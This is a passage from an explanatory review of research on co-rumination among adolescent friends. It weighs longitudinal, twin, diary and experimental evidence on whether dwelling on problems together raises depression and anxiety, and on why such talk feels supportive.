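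In a follow-up study, *Co-Rumination Predicts the Onset of Depressive Disorders During Adolescence* (2011), Stone, Hankin, Gibb and Abela measured adolescents' co-rumination and then tracked episodes of depression over two years. Those who had co-ruminated more became depressed sooner, and their episodes were more severe and lasted longer. The earlier onset remained after the researchers controlled for symptoms and rumination at the start. This is the strongest evidence linking co-rumination to symptoms, because the study looked at depressive illness and measured co-rumination before the episodes occurred.

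The finding by Stone and her colleagues also seems hard to reconcile with Rose's 2002 regression, in which co-rumination was associated with fewer symptoms among pupils who ruminated equally. But Rose asked who had more symptoms at one moment, while Stone and her colleagues asked who would become ill later. An adolescent who co-ruminates a lot but does not yet brood alone might have few symptoms at the time and still become ill later.

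The newest of these studies narrows the claim to a smaller group. *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression in Offspring of Mothers* (Lind and Gibb, 2026) followed 214 children, aged 8 to 14 at the start, with interviews every six months for two years. The mothers of 106 children had had major depression during the child's lifetime, and the mothers of the other 108 had never had a depressive disorder. No child was depressed at the start, but 16 became depressed during the study, including 11 whose mothers had a history of major depression.

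Among children of mothers with a history of depression, each extra point of co-rumination was associated with an 85 percent higher rate of new episodes of depression. Among the other children, co-rumination did not significantly predict depression, and the estimated association was negative. Lind and Gibb suggest that children of depressed mothers face more stress, so they have more bad things to talk about, and co-rumination then adds to their existing risk.

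There were only sixteen cases, five of them in the comparison group, so one or two more depressed children could have changed the result. Lind and Gibb call for larger samples. Among children of mothers with a history, those who co-ruminated more had more symptoms at the start and still had more two years later, but the gap did not widen. That looks more like a lasting difference between children than a downward spiral in which talk makes them steadily worse.

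### Girls, boys and age

Girls co-ruminate more than boys in most studies, but the size of the gap varies. The earlier meta-analysis put the average gap at 0.55 of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen girl would score higher than a randomly chosen boy about 65 times in 100. Rose, Carlson and Waller found a much larger gap of 1.27 standard deviations among seventh- and ninth-graders, while Calmes and Roberts found 0.69 among college students. Stone, Uhrlass and Gibb found no significant gap, and suggest this may be because they recruited families according to the mother's history of depression.

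The evidence mostly suggests that co-rumination is no more strongly linked to symptoms in girls than in boys. Both meta-analyses found no significant gender difference in the link, and Malamut and Andrews found none in Finland. Lind and Gibb report that Badawi and Ingram's 2025 systematic review also found little evidence of a difference by sex or age. However, Luo and Luo (2025) surveyed 765 Chinese adolescents for *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* and found that the link did differ between girls and boys after they controlled for personality.

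If girls simply co-ruminate more than boys, that could still help explain why more girls become depressed, which was the question Rose began with. In the 2011 study by Stone and her colleagues, differences in co-rumination helped account for girls' earlier onset of depression. But the contribution appears small in the pooled figures. Multiplying the average gap in co-rumination (0.55) by its average correlation with depressive symptoms (.128) gives a gap in symptoms of only 0.07 of a standard deviation. If depression is the top end of the symptom scale and 10 percent of boys have it, a gap of that size would mean that about 11 percent of girls have it.

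The larger figures, a gap of 1.27 and a correlation of .26, would put girls at about 17 percent, a substantial difference but still smaller than the twofold to threefold gap in actual risk. Both calculations also assume that co-rumination causes the symptoms, but Luo and Luo offer another explanation for part of the pattern. In their data, girls' higher neuroticism (a tendency to feel worry, sadness and anger easily) explained why they co-ruminated more than boys, so girls might co-ruminate more because they are already more distressed.

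Young people co-ruminate more as they get older. Among the 81 children in the study by Stone, Uhrlass and Gibb, age and co-rumination correlated at .23. But co-rumination doesn't clearly become more harmful with age during the school years. Malamut and Andrews found no difference by age among pupils in grades 4 to 9, and Dong and colleagues found a weaker link with depressive symptoms in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults. Researchers have concentrated on adolescents because depression becomes common at that age, not because co-rumination is more strongly linked to symptoms then.

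### Who gains and who loses

A small average correlation can hide large effects on some girls. Co-rumination could make a few girls much worse and leave the rest unchanged, or it could help some and harm slightly more. In Starr and Davila's study of 83 girls, co-rumination predicted no overall change in depressive symptoms, but it predicted a rise for girls with more romantic experience and a fall for girls with less. Girls with boyfriends and crushes may have had more painful things to talk about. The sample was small, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

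Socially anxious teenagers, who fear being judged or embarrassed by others, may be among those who benefit from co-rumination. Van Zalk and Tillfors found that social anxiety predicted a later rise in depressive symptoms, but less strongly for teenagers who co-ruminated a lot with their online friend. Anxious teenagers who co-ruminated little had the most depressive symptoms eight months later. The researchers think that talking at length with anyone relieves loneliness and gives practice in talking. However, they did not measure ordinary self-disclosure, so a friend who listened without going over everything again might have protected these teenagers equally well. They also found the protection over only the first of the two intervals they examined.

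Van Zalk and Tillfors collected their data between 2010 and 2012, when the teenagers mostly typed to each other on computers, so their results may not apply to friends talking in person. Battaglini, Rnic and colleagues (2024), in *Communication modality matters*, found that co-rumination in person and co-rumination through digital media had different links with later depression and friendship quality. Researchers who combine the two may therefore hide these differences, and a finding about Hanna's talks with Ruth may not apply to their messages.

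Other researchers have looked for different outcomes among adolescents. Luo and Luo describe work by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which some adolescents tended to get better friendships from co-rumination without more symptoms, while others were more prone to the symptoms. Tilton-Weaver and Rose found similar differences using latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers. Malamut and Andrews summarize this work as showing that some adolescents only benefit, some are only harmed, and some experience both. On this view, "trade-off" describes the group average but fits many individuals poorly, because some get the benefit and others get the symptoms.

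Personality might help predict which girls will have symptoms if they co-ruminate. Luo and Luo found that more extraverted, neurotic and open adolescents co-ruminated more, and that the link between co-rumination and symptoms was stronger among the highly neurotic. The link was weaker for depression among conscientious adolescents and for anxiety among agreeable ones. But Luo and Luo surveyed everyone only once, and neuroticism overlaps heavily with symptoms of anxiety, so an adolescent who is already distressed will tend to score high on both.

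Lind and Gibb's result suggests looking at family history instead, which a current low mood can't inflate. Both approaches indicate that the young people most likely to be harmed are those already at risk of depression, who are also likely to have the most to talk about.

### What the studies leave open about cause

These researchers measured co-rumination and what it correlated with, but none of them changed how much anyone co-ruminated, so each result has to be checked against other explanations.

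One possibility is that distress comes first. Teenagers with more depressive symptoms at the second Swedish survey co-ruminated more at the third (a coefficient of .16), while co-rumination did not predict later symptoms. Rose, Carlson and Waller found that each predicted the other among girls. Follow-ups that control for earlier symptoms reduce this problem but don't remove it. A girl who is beginning to feel hopeless in a way the questionnaire misses may already be talking more about her problems, and symptoms that show up six months later would then look like a result of the talk.

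The link between co-rumination and symptoms may also arise because the same person reports both. In *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination*, pupils who reported more co-rumination also reported more anxiety and depression, but their teachers did not rate them as more anxious or depressed. Teachers may have missed the symptoms, since pupils can hide sadness more easily than bad behaviour. Clinical interviews with both mother and child, such as those by Lind and Gibb, are a better check on symptoms, but even there only the child reported the co-rumination.

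Outside causes, such as genes, a tense home or a bad year at school, can also produce both the talk and the distress. Comparing identical twins helps rule out the first two. They have virtually the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so if the twin who co-ruminates more is also more anxious, neither their genes nor their shared home can explain the difference. Dirghangi and colleagues made this comparison in *Co-rumination cultivates anxiety* (2015), and Luo and Luo report that differences in co-rumination predicted differences in anxiety. The comparison doesn't rule out causes that affected only one twin. If Hanna had an identical sister who had been invited to the party, Hanna would be both the more anxious twin and the one with something to discuss.

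Comparing an adolescent with herself at other times also rules out genes and lasting family circumstances as explanations for a link between co-rumination and symptoms. In surveys where adolescents in the Dutch study reported more co-rumination than usual, they reported no more depressive symptoms than usual. The researchers conclude that the harms may reflect differences between people, and that co-rumination may do more good than harm.

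The twin result and the Dutch result don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns anxiety and the other depression. The Dutch study could also have missed short-lived harm. If an evening with Ruth lowers Hanna's mood until the weekend, a few widely spaced surveys are unlikely to catch it, and co-rumination varies a good deal from day to day. Van Zalk and Tillfors raise the same doubt about the eight-month gaps in their own study. But to bring on depression, the harm would have to build up, and the Dutch and Swedish follow-ups found no sign of that on average.

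Lind and Gibb say their findings don't show that co-rumination causes depression. They treat it as a marker that could help doctors or schools find children at risk, whether or not the talk itself does harm. To test whether it is a cause, they write, researchers would have to see whether depression rises or falls when co-rumination changes. Researchers using surveys have to wait for that change to happen, but in an experiment they can ask pairs of friends to dwell on a problem and compare them with pairs who talked about something else.

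## How dwelling on problems together could raise distress

Psychologists at Ohio University ran a strict version of that experiment, in which every pair of friends talked about a problem but only some were told to co-ruminate. The pairs told to co-ruminate found the conversation more stressful. To cause depression months later, though, the distress would have to last beyond the conversation. Researchers have proposed four ways this could happen. Co-rumination could keep the body under stress, teach a girl to brood when she is alone, draw her into new conflicts, or spread one friend's low mood to the other.

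### Co-ruminating on instruction

Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, recruited 172 pairs of close friends. The friends were students with an average age of about 19, and 77 percent were women. Each wrote down two current problems that did not involve the other friend and rated their severity. The researchers then randomly picked one friend in each pair to talk about the worse of their two problems while the other responded.

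Ninety pairs of friends were told to stay on the topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dig into the bad feelings. The other 82 pairs were told to talk as they naturally would. Everyone had three minutes alone to gather their thoughts, and then the friends talked for eight minutes. Hanna and Ruth would probably have co-ruminated under either set of instructions, so the experiment compares more co-rumination with less and may understate the effect of co-ruminating at all.

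These are the average ratings for both friends together. The last column divides the gap between the groups by the standard deviation. (The paper's own list of averages swaps the labels of the first two rows, as its rating scales and regression results show.)

| Rating | Scale | Natural talk | Told to co-ruminate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rumination, according to the friends | 1 to 7 | 4.38 | 5.34 | 0.80 |
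| Co-rumination, according to observers | 0 to 5 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 0.56 |
| Stressed and upset during the talk | 1 to 7 | 1.92 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Rumination during the talk | 1 to 7 | 3.12 | 3.44 | 0.25 |
| Feeling that the friend was responsive | 1 to 7 | 6.24 | 6.44 | 0.27 |

Friends told to co-ruminate were more stressed, but their average of 2.62 is still low on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". The questions were about the conversation itself, so the answers don't show whether anyone still felt bad the next morning. Because the researchers had told these friends to dig into their bad feelings, they may also have expected to feel upset.

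The result for rumination is harder to interpret. One of the four statements that measured it was "I kept going over and over the same thing", which is nearly what the instructions told the friends to do, so agreement with it may show only that they followed the instructions.

Among women, listeners ruminated about half a point more when they were told to co-ruminate, while those who talked about their own problem ruminated about equally under both sets of instructions. If Hanna had been in the experiment, she might have gone over the party just as much in a natural conversation. However, both friends felt more stress when they were told to co-ruminate.

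Tudder and colleagues did not compare co-rumination with problem solving, and they leave that to later experiments. Another team tried a comparison with distraction, described in *Rumination Versus Distraction*. The researchers lowered participants' mood and then, with a friend present, gave them a standard laboratory task that directs people to think either about their feelings or about neutral things. Distraction normally improves a bad mood more than rumination does, but in this experiment the two had the same effect.

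The researchers concluded that the task had failed to produce rumination and distraction in that setting, so the experiment can't show whether Ruth should have said yes to the film. One explanation they discuss is that friends who are together already help each other manage their feelings. The failure is a reason to be careful about applying results from people who brood alone to friends who are together. Neither experiment tests the claim, in the paper on the Dutch school trial, that friends feel worse mainly when they don't try to distract themselves or solve the problem.

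Zeng, Holtmaat and colleagues (2025) published a plan for a closer test with 150 couples in *From dyadic coping to emotional sharing and multimodal interpersonal synchrony*. Each couple has four eight-minute conversations. The listener responds naturally in two of them and in the other two follows Tudder's instructions to co-ruminate, which resemble what Ruth does when she asks Hanna to repeat a story. The researchers measure each person's mood and appraisal of the event before and after talking.

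The plan contains predictions but no results. Zeng and colleagues expect people to feel at least as good after co-ruminating as after natural talk, because they feel closer to their partner. They also expect co-ruminating to change people's view of the event less than natural talk does. If they are right, a single co-ruminating conversation would harm Hanna mostly by leaving her interpretation of the party unchanged, and asking her how she feels straight afterwards would not reveal that harm.

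### Stress in the body

Researchers have also looked for physical signs of stress, which people can't easily change to give the answer they think an experimenter wants. The hypothesis is that going over a problem sets off a stress response, and that frequent co-rumination does so repeatedly, eventually harming health and mood. Kovács and colleagues, who ran the Hungarian diary study, describe the general idea that thinking about a stressful event can keep the body's response going after the event is over, so the thinking is itself a source of stress.

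Byrd-Craven and colleagues tested the start of this chain with young women, in papers from 2008 and 2011. According to Tudder and colleagues, some pairs of friends discussed problems while others talked about something else. Co-ruminating more was linked to higher levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva only among the pairs who discussed problems.

The title of the 2008 paper, *Co-ruminating increases stress hormone levels in women*, is stronger than this evidence allows. The researchers decided which pairs would discuss problems, but not how much those pairs would co-ruminate. Women with worse problems may have dwelt on them more and already been under more stress.

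Tudder and colleagues removed that difficulty by controlling the instructions, and measured heart and blood vessel activity instead of cortisol. When people feel able to cope with a demand, the heart pumps more blood and the vessels widen, a pattern psychologists call challenge. In the pattern they call threat, the demand seems too much, and the vessels widen less and resist blood flow. The researchers compared resistance in the first minute of the conversation with resistance in the last minute of a rest period.

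Among women who talked about their own problem, resistance rose more in those instructed to co-ruminate. The gap was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, though the data were compatible with anything from almost no gap to about 0.7. Women who listened showed no gap. There were too few men to draw conclusions about them.

The effect was short-lived, and the women who reacted most strongly in the first minute got used to the conversation quickly. One minute is hardly long enough to go over anything repeatedly, so the reaction may reflect the prospect of dwelling on a painful problem more than the dwelling itself. Tudder and colleagues found that the difference between talkers and listeners remained after they controlled for how demanding people found the instructions and how much they usually co-ruminated.

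An experiment supports the first step in this process, but only in women and for about a minute. None of these studies measured whether repeated co-rumination keeps cortisol high over weeks, or whether people whose bodies react more strongly become depressed later. Tudder and colleagues therefore call for long-term studies that measure cortisol.

### Brooding alone afterwards

The best-supported explanation is that dwelling on problems together leads to solitary rumination, which raises distress. Hanna and Ruth spend their evenings asking why things happened and what will go wrong next. Hanna gets used to treating problems this way and asks herself the same questions in bed, where nobody is there to change the subject. This keeps her mood low. Rose's 2002 regressions already pointed to this explanation.

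In *Preliminary evidence that co-rumination fosters adolescents' depression risk by increasing rumination* (2015), Stone and Gibb surveyed 201 first-year high-school students twice, six months apart, to test whether co-rumination leads to depressive symptoms by increasing solitary rumination. Students who co-ruminated more at the start had a larger rise in solitary rumination, and rumination predicted a rise in depressive symptoms. Co-rumination had no significant direct effect on the change in symptoms. With only two surveys, Stone and Gibb couldn't show that the rise in rumination came before the rise in symptoms, which would take at least three.

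Bastin, Luyckx and colleagues (2021), in *Co-rumination and depressive symptoms in adolescence*, surveyed 1,549 young people aged 9 to 17 three times, a year apart. Co-rumination at the first survey did not predict depressive symptoms two years later. It did have an indirect effect through brooding, as those who co-ruminated more tended to brood more afterwards, and those who brooded more tended to have more symptoms later. The pattern was the same for girls and boys and for younger and older pupils.

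Co-rumination can affect symptoms through brooding even when a study finds that it does not predict symptoms. One reason is that two modest links in a chain produce a very small total effect. Suppose one standard deviation more co-rumination raised later brooding by 0.1 of a standard deviation, and one standard deviation more brooding raised symptoms by 0.2. Co-rumination would then raise symptoms by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 of a standard deviation. Researchers could detect each link in a large sample and still miss the total effect.

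Another possible reason is that co-rumination also does some good. The Dutch study *More benefits than costs* suggested that it could lower symptoms by improving friendships, which would hide part of the harm. Either way, co-rumination could increase depression through brooding and still leave the average adolescent hardly more depressed.

Two diary studies followed the link from day to day. In the Hungarian study, students rated each evening how much they had dwelt on their feelings and problems and worried about what could happen. On days when they co-ruminated more than usual, they also dwelt and worried more than usual (a within-person correlation of .39). Students who dwelt and worried more in general also co-ruminated somewhat more (a between-person correlation of .20).

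These figures can't show whether the talk or the thinking came first, because the students reported both at the end of the same day. Kovács and colleagues could not test whether one day's talk predicted the next day's thinking, because they had co-rumination scores only for the third of evenings on which students had discussed a problem. They also point out that their questions about dwelling and worrying did not exclude time spent with other people. A student who spent the evening as Hanna did could truthfully agree that she had been dwelling on her problems, so the two scores may partly measure the same conversation.

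Another result from this diary study is in some doubt. Kovács and colleagues write that the link between co-rumination and dwelling was stronger on days when something bad had happened, but the coefficient they print for this is negative (−0.243). Its meaning depends on how they coded "yes" and "no" as numbers, which the paper doesn't state. If a bad day counted as 1 and an ordinary day as 0, the link would be weaker on bad days (a slope of 0.39, compared with 0.63). If "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 2, it would be stronger (0.39, compared with 0.15), as they describe. The result was only just significant (p = .046), so it shouldn't be given much weight until someone confirms the coding.

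The other diary study, by Aldrich and colleagues (2019), did compare one day with the next. Kovács and colleagues report that adolescents in the study who co-ruminated on one day ruminated more by themselves the next day, while more solitary rumination was not followed by more co-rumination the day after. This is the order the chain requires, though an ongoing bad event could produce the same pattern if teenagers tend to talk first and brood later.

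The last link, from brooding to low mood, has the strongest support, because experimenters can tell people to ruminate or to distract themselves and then compare their moods. The evidence that talk leads to solitary brooding is correlational. To test that link, researchers would need to assign pairs of friends to co-ruminate or not, as Tudder and colleagues did, and then ask them over several days what they think about when alone.

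### New trouble with other people

Co-rumination might also give people more to be upset about. Psychologists call it "stress generation" when depressed people's own behaviour brings on further stressful events, especially quarrels and rejection. Suppose Hanna and Ruth decide, without checking, that the classmate has hated Hanna since the spring. On Monday Hanna ignores her in the corridor. The classmate, who may not have disliked Hanna before, complains to her friends, and by Wednesday several people who had no opinion about Hanna are avoiding her.

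Hankin, Stone and Wright studied this route in the 2010 follow-up that linked co-rumination to rising depressive symptoms in both girls and boys. They surveyed adolescents several times and treated co-rumination, trouble with other people and symptoms as influencing one another over time.

Rose, Glick and colleagues (2017), in *Co-Rumination Exacerbates Stress Generation among Adolescents with Depressive Symptoms*, found the effect in a narrower group. Girls with more depressive symptoms went on to have more stress with their peers, but only if they co-ruminated a lot with their friends. On this evidence, co-rumination makes trouble more likely for girls who are already low, not for everyone who does it. This fits Lind and Gibb's result for the children of mothers with a history of depression.

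Solitary rumination may lead to similar trouble. In *Interpersonal Stress Generation as a Mechanism Linking Rumination to Internalizing Symptoms*, McLaughlin and Nolen-Hoeksema (2012) followed 1,065 adolescents for seven months. Those who ruminated more were later victimized by their peers more often, which helped explain why their symptoms rose. *Rumination Versus Distraction* suggests that people who ruminate may ask for reassurance too often or seek out criticism, and that others grow tired of it. If so, the two routes could combine. Hanna's talks with Ruth could lead her to brood, and the brooding could make her harder to be around.

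The kind of problem friends discuss also seems to matter. Balsamo and colleagues cite work by Nicolai, Laney and Mezulis in which co-rumination about problems with other people mattered in a way that co-rumination about other problems did not. Kovács and colleagues add that problems with other people tend to set off more co-rumination because they are ambiguous and take more effort to interpret. Hanna and Ruth can keep speculating about a missing invitation, for example, whereas a failed exam usually has a known mark and a resit date.

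All the evidence for this route is correlational, and the trouble may come before the talk. Teenagers whose classmates are starting to turn on them may discuss it with their friends before it is bad enough to show up in a survey. None of these researchers recorded what friends decide about a third person and then what they do to that person, which would be a direct test.

### Passing distress to a friend

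Ruth could also end up worse off. She hears about the party for three hours, feels Hanna's humiliation almost as her own, and goes to bed wondering who dislikes her. Tudder and colleagues mention research by Smith and Rose (2011) in which people listening to a co-ruminating friend tended to become distressed as if the problem were theirs. In Tudder and colleagues' own experiment, co-ruminating increased stress in listeners as well as talkers, although the listeners' blood vessels showed no extra sign of threat. So there is some experimental evidence that one friend's problem can distress the other within a conversation, which is the first step in this process.

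In *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* (2012), Schwartz-Mette and Rose followed 274 pairs of same-sex friends, in the same school grades that Rose had surveyed in 2002, for six months. They found what researchers call contagion: young people whose friends had more depressive symptoms became more depressed, and anxiety also spread between friends among girls and older boys.

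The two researchers then tested which kind of talk could account for this spread of distress between friends. Co-rumination accounted for the spread of depression among adolescents and of anxiety among girls and older boys, but ordinary self-disclosure did not. This is one of the clearer reasons to think that the features specific to co-rumination matter, because friends who confided in each other without dwelling on their problems did not seem to pass on their distress in this way. Depression also spread among the younger children, but co-rumination did not account for it, so there must be other ways for it to spread. *Peer Influence during Adolescence* also treats co-rumination as only one of several proposed explanations.

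Friends can be alike for reasons other than talking. They choose each other partly because they are similar, and they share classes, teachers and enemies. Haeffel and Hames (2014) avoided the effect of choice by studying 103 pairs of first-year university students randomly assigned to share a room. Students whose roommates had high cognitive vulnerability, a style of thinking that makes people prone to depression, tended to become more vulnerable themselves. Those whose vulnerability increased had more depressive symptoms later.

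Since the students did not pick their roommates, the spread is unlikely to reflect similar people seeking each other out. But Haeffel and Hames's result concerns a style of thinking and doesn't show that talk passed it on. A student might pick up a gloomy outlook from seeing how a roommate reacts to a bad mark, without any long conversation. Together with Schwartz-Mette and Rose's study, the result makes contagion plausible, but the evidence that co-rumination plays a role is still correlational.

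If contagion of distress between friends causes much of the harm, a girl's risk would depend on how distressed her friend is as well as on how many hours they talk. Two cheerful girls who co-ruminate have little distress to pass on. Surveys that cover only one girl's talks and symptoms would therefore miss part of the effect, and it would be better to measure her friend's distress too.

### Which comes first

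People who are already distressed have more reason to talk about their problems, which could explain much of the link without any of these four routes. In the Hungarian diaries, students discussed a problem on about 53 percent of days when something bad had happened (229 of 436) and on about 27 percent of other days (318 of 1,169), based on counts reported by Kovács and colleagues. Students who were worriers by temperament also co-ruminated more. Bad events and a worried temperament therefore come before at least some of the talk.

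Follow-up studies disagree about whether distress leads to more co-rumination over longer periods. It did among the Swedish teenagers at one interval, and among the girls surveyed by Rose, Carlson and Waller. In the larger study by Bastin, Luyckx and colleagues, neither brooding nor depressive symptoms predicted a later increase in co-rumination. The studies may all be right, since a girl can turn to her friend on the evening of a bad day without co-ruminating more a year later. The reverse explanation, that distress leads to co-rumination, would then explain links within a single survey better than links across years.

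Comparing people with themselves doesn't settle the matter either. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,504 adolescents seven times over four years. When adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, they also had, on average, more symptoms of depression and anxiety and felt closer to their friends. The Dutch study found the link with friendship but not with depression. This study had three times as many participants and more surveys, so it had a better chance of detecting a small effect. The adolescents whose symptoms rose most with extra co-rumination also tended to gain less closeness from it, so friendship may not make up for the harm. But the surveys measured co-rumination and symptoms at the same time, so the results can't show which came first.

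Tudder and colleagues' experiment is the only study of co-rumination here that rules out the reverse explanation, that distress causes co-rumination, because the researchers, not the friends, decided who would co-ruminate. However, the experiment covers eight minutes. The table shows that the evidence is weaker for proposed effects that last longer.

| Proposed link | Best evidence | How long it covers |
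|---|---|---|
| Co-ruminating makes both friends more stressed | Experiment | The conversation |
| Co-ruminating produces a threat response in women who tell their problem | Experiment | The first minute |
| Co-ruminating raises cortisol | Correlation | The conversation |
| Co-ruminating leads to brooding alone | Correlation, with the talk measured first | A day to a year |
| Brooding alone prolongs low mood | Experiments | One laboratory session |
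| Co-ruminating brings new trouble with peers | Correlation, mainly for girls who already have symptoms | Months |
| Co-ruminating passes symptoms to a friend | Correlation, with repeated surveys | Six months |

An experiment on the longer links would have to change how friends talk for weeks or months. Researchers could hardly ask distressed teenagers to dwell on their problems for that long, so they are more likely to teach some of them to do it less. The Dutch school trial takes this approach, with a mindfulness programme for secondary-school girls. Even if the girls' symptoms fell, the mindfulness lessons could have helped them directly, without changing how they talk with friends. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to show that symptoms fell most among the pairs who cut down on rehashing and speculation, and that the talk changed before the symptoms did.

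## Why it feels like good support, and which conversations help more

Teaching girls to co-ruminate less is hard partly because they enjoy it. Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, which runs the Dutch school trial, reports that the pleasant feeling of connection strengthens girls' friendships and makes them less motivated to practise other ways of talking about their worries.

The timing of the effects probably makes this worse. When Hanna goes home at eleven, she feels close to Ruth, and she can see why, since Ruth has spent the whole evening listening. She also feels low, and the obvious cause is the party. If the talk leads her to brood in bed, that will happen hours later, while she is thinking about the classmate. So she is likely to credit Ruth with the closeness and blame the classmate for the low mood and the brooding.

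Vuijk and Norrgren (2026), in *Prevention of excessive co-rumination in adolescent girls*, give a similar account. They argue that the stress of these conversations may begin largely outside a girl's awareness, while she notices the reassurance and closeness and learns to expect them next time. The uncertainty also remains. Hanna feels less alone with the problem but still doesn't know why the girl left her out, so she has a reason to go back to Ruth tomorrow. Vuijk and Norrgren call this a "relief-without-resolution loop". Their paper is a theoretical review, so it offers an explanation for why the habit might last but doesn't test it.

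In *Co‐rumination between friends*, researchers observed 554 adolescents, aged 14 and a half on average, as each discussed problems with a friend. The adolescents reported what the friend had provided during the talk, how they saw the problem afterwards, and what they generally expected from telling people their problems. They answered the last question again nine months later. The good things the friend provided seemed to matter more than a gloomier view of the problem in predicting those expectations. Adolescents may therefore judge a talk more by how their friend treated them than by what it did for the problem.

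This account holds only if co-rumination does delayed harm that friends overlook, and many adolescents may not be harmed. The Dutch survey that compared adolescents with themselves over time found no rise in depressive symptoms when they co-ruminated more, so they may not be mistaken in liking these conversations.

Some people may also like such talk because it confirms their opinion of themselves, even an unflattering one. Psychologists call this preference self-verification. If Hanna already thinks nobody likes her, Ruth's agreement that the classmate hates her fits that belief. Depressed people sometimes look for negative feedback, and *Best friends’ and adolescents’ depressive symptoms in early adolescence* describes a theory in which this habit upsets the people close to them and damages the relationship. But co-rumination usually goes with better friendships, and much of it concerns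 other people's faults. Ruth's company that evening is also evidence against the idea that nobody likes Hanna. Self-verification probably matters most for girls who already feel low and whose talk turns to what is wrong with them.

### Replies that keep the talk going

Rose and colleagues observed 314 pairs of adolescent friends to find which replies prolong problem talk, in *An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships* (2014). When one co-ruminating friend mentioned a problem, the other tended to answer with an engaged statement, such as a question or a supportive remark, which drew out more talk about it. Most people would call these replies good listening. When Ruth asks "What did she say then?" or says "That's awful," she shows Hanna that she cares and also invites her to go on.

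The researchers also found that four of the five features of co-rumination (extensive problem talk, rehashing, speculation and mutual encouragement) were associated with better friendships, while the fifth, dwelling on bad feelings, was associated with internalizing symptoms. The usual questionnaire can't show this because it gives only a single score.

If dwelling is the harmful part, Hanna and Ruth could keep their long talks, and even their guesswork, and drop the half hour on how humiliating it all was. But dwelling may be a sign of distress rather than its cause. The result also doesn't fully fit with Bastin and colleagues, who counted guessing about bad consequences as part of co-brooding, the kind of talk that was associated with more symptoms in girls.

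### Why telling the story isn't enough

Talking repeatedly about an upsetting event is normal. Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain, has studied what he calls the social sharing of emotion, which means telling other people about an emotional event and how it felt. Nils and Rimé (2012) report in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* that people do this after 80 to 95 percent of emotional episodes. They usually start soon after the event and tell several people, several times. The stronger the emotion, the more often they talk about it.

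Most people also believe that such talk relieves the emotion, including an overwhelming majority in both a European and an Asian sample. The research Nils and Rimé review doesn't support this belief. People were no less upset about events they had shared than about events they had kept secret. In experiments by Zech and Rimé, people who talked to an experimenter about a past emotional event recovered no better than people who talked about something else. They still rated the conversation as more beneficial, and said they understood the event better and felt closer to the listener.

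Rimé explains that when people tell the story, they recall the event and interpret it in the same way as before, so the same emotion returns. He lists three kinds of thought that can prolong an emotion: a goal that the event blocked, an expectation that it contradicted, and the person's original appraisal of it. Hanna wanted to belong to that group of girls, expected the classmate to be friendly, and now thinks that the classmate hates her. She can tell Ruth what happened in the corridor three times without changing any of these thoughts.

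Rimé therefore distinguishes two kinds of support. Socio-affective support, such as saying "Of course you're hurt", offers comfort, sympathy, agreement and closeness. He expects it to calm people for a few hours and bring them closer to the listener. Cognitive support, such as asking whether the girl only invited the swimming club, helps people see the event differently. He expects it to lead to recovery, meaning that the event upsets them less when they come back to it.

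In everyday life, people mostly get socio-affective support. When researchers ask people why they share bad experiences, most mention wanting comfort, support or validation, and few mention wanting a new view of what happened. Soon after the event, people tend to hold on to their own view of it. The more intense the story, the less listeners say and the more they comfort the speaker by moving closer or touching them.

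Kovács and colleagues describe co-rumination as a form of socio-affective support. Each friend stirs up the other's feelings, and both enjoy the sense of sharing them. But if neither offers a new interpretation, the talk may not help them recover.

### The experiment on venting

Nils and Rimé tested this model with 89 psychology students, each of whom brought a close friend, partner or sibling. The companion watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film with scenes about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. The student, who hadn't seen the film, then talked with the companion about it for five to ten minutes. All the students asked the same basic questions, such as which part was the most shocking.

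The researchers varied how the students listened in two ways. Some students had to be warm, listening with empathy and sympathy, while others had to stay emotionally neutral. Some also had to reframe the film. They said that their companion's feelings were normal but could be overcome by thinking of the good that such pictures had done, including tougher penalties for sex tourism in Thailand and the closure of the cattle markets in the film. They added that people also do wonderful things, such as looking for vaccines. The other students gave no opinion.

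Two days later, 81 of the companions came back and watched the film again. These are their average ratings.

| How the student listened | Upset, straight after talking (1 to 10) | Upset, two days later (1 to 10) | Closeness to the student, straight after (1 to 7) | Benefit of the talk, rated two days later (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, no reframing | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Warm, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
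| Neutral, no reframing | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |

Reframing lowered distress. Companions who had heard the positive view were less upset than the others right after the talk and still 1.4 points less upset two days later, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also had more faith in human nature.

People who talked to a warm listener felt closer to that listener and less lonely straight afterwards, but they were also more upset by the film. Two days later, warmth made no significant difference to how upset, close or lonely they felt. The gap in loneliness had only shrunk from about 4.5 points to 3.4 on a 20-to-100 scale, though, so a larger study might have found that it lasted.

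The benefit ratings are the most relevant result for co-rumination. They combined how much people agreed that the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective, and reduced their negative feelings. People who talked to warm listeners tended to give higher ratings (4.51 against 3.96), although the difference fell just short of significance. Reframing had no significant effect on the ratings, even though it was the only thing that had reduced negative feelings. People seem to have mistakenly taken feeling comforted as a sign that they had recovered. The college friends in *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* may have made the same mistake when they thought their problem was more solved after getting stuck on it together.

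Nils and Rimé's experiment compared people who talked to sympathetic listeners with people who talked to detached ones. Because everyone talked, it can't support their conclusion that putting an emotion into words makes it worse for a while. An earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues, which they also describe, included people who watched an upsetting film and then didn't talk. People who talked to a listener who challenged their view recovered better than this silent group, but people who talked alone or to a listener who validated what they said did not.

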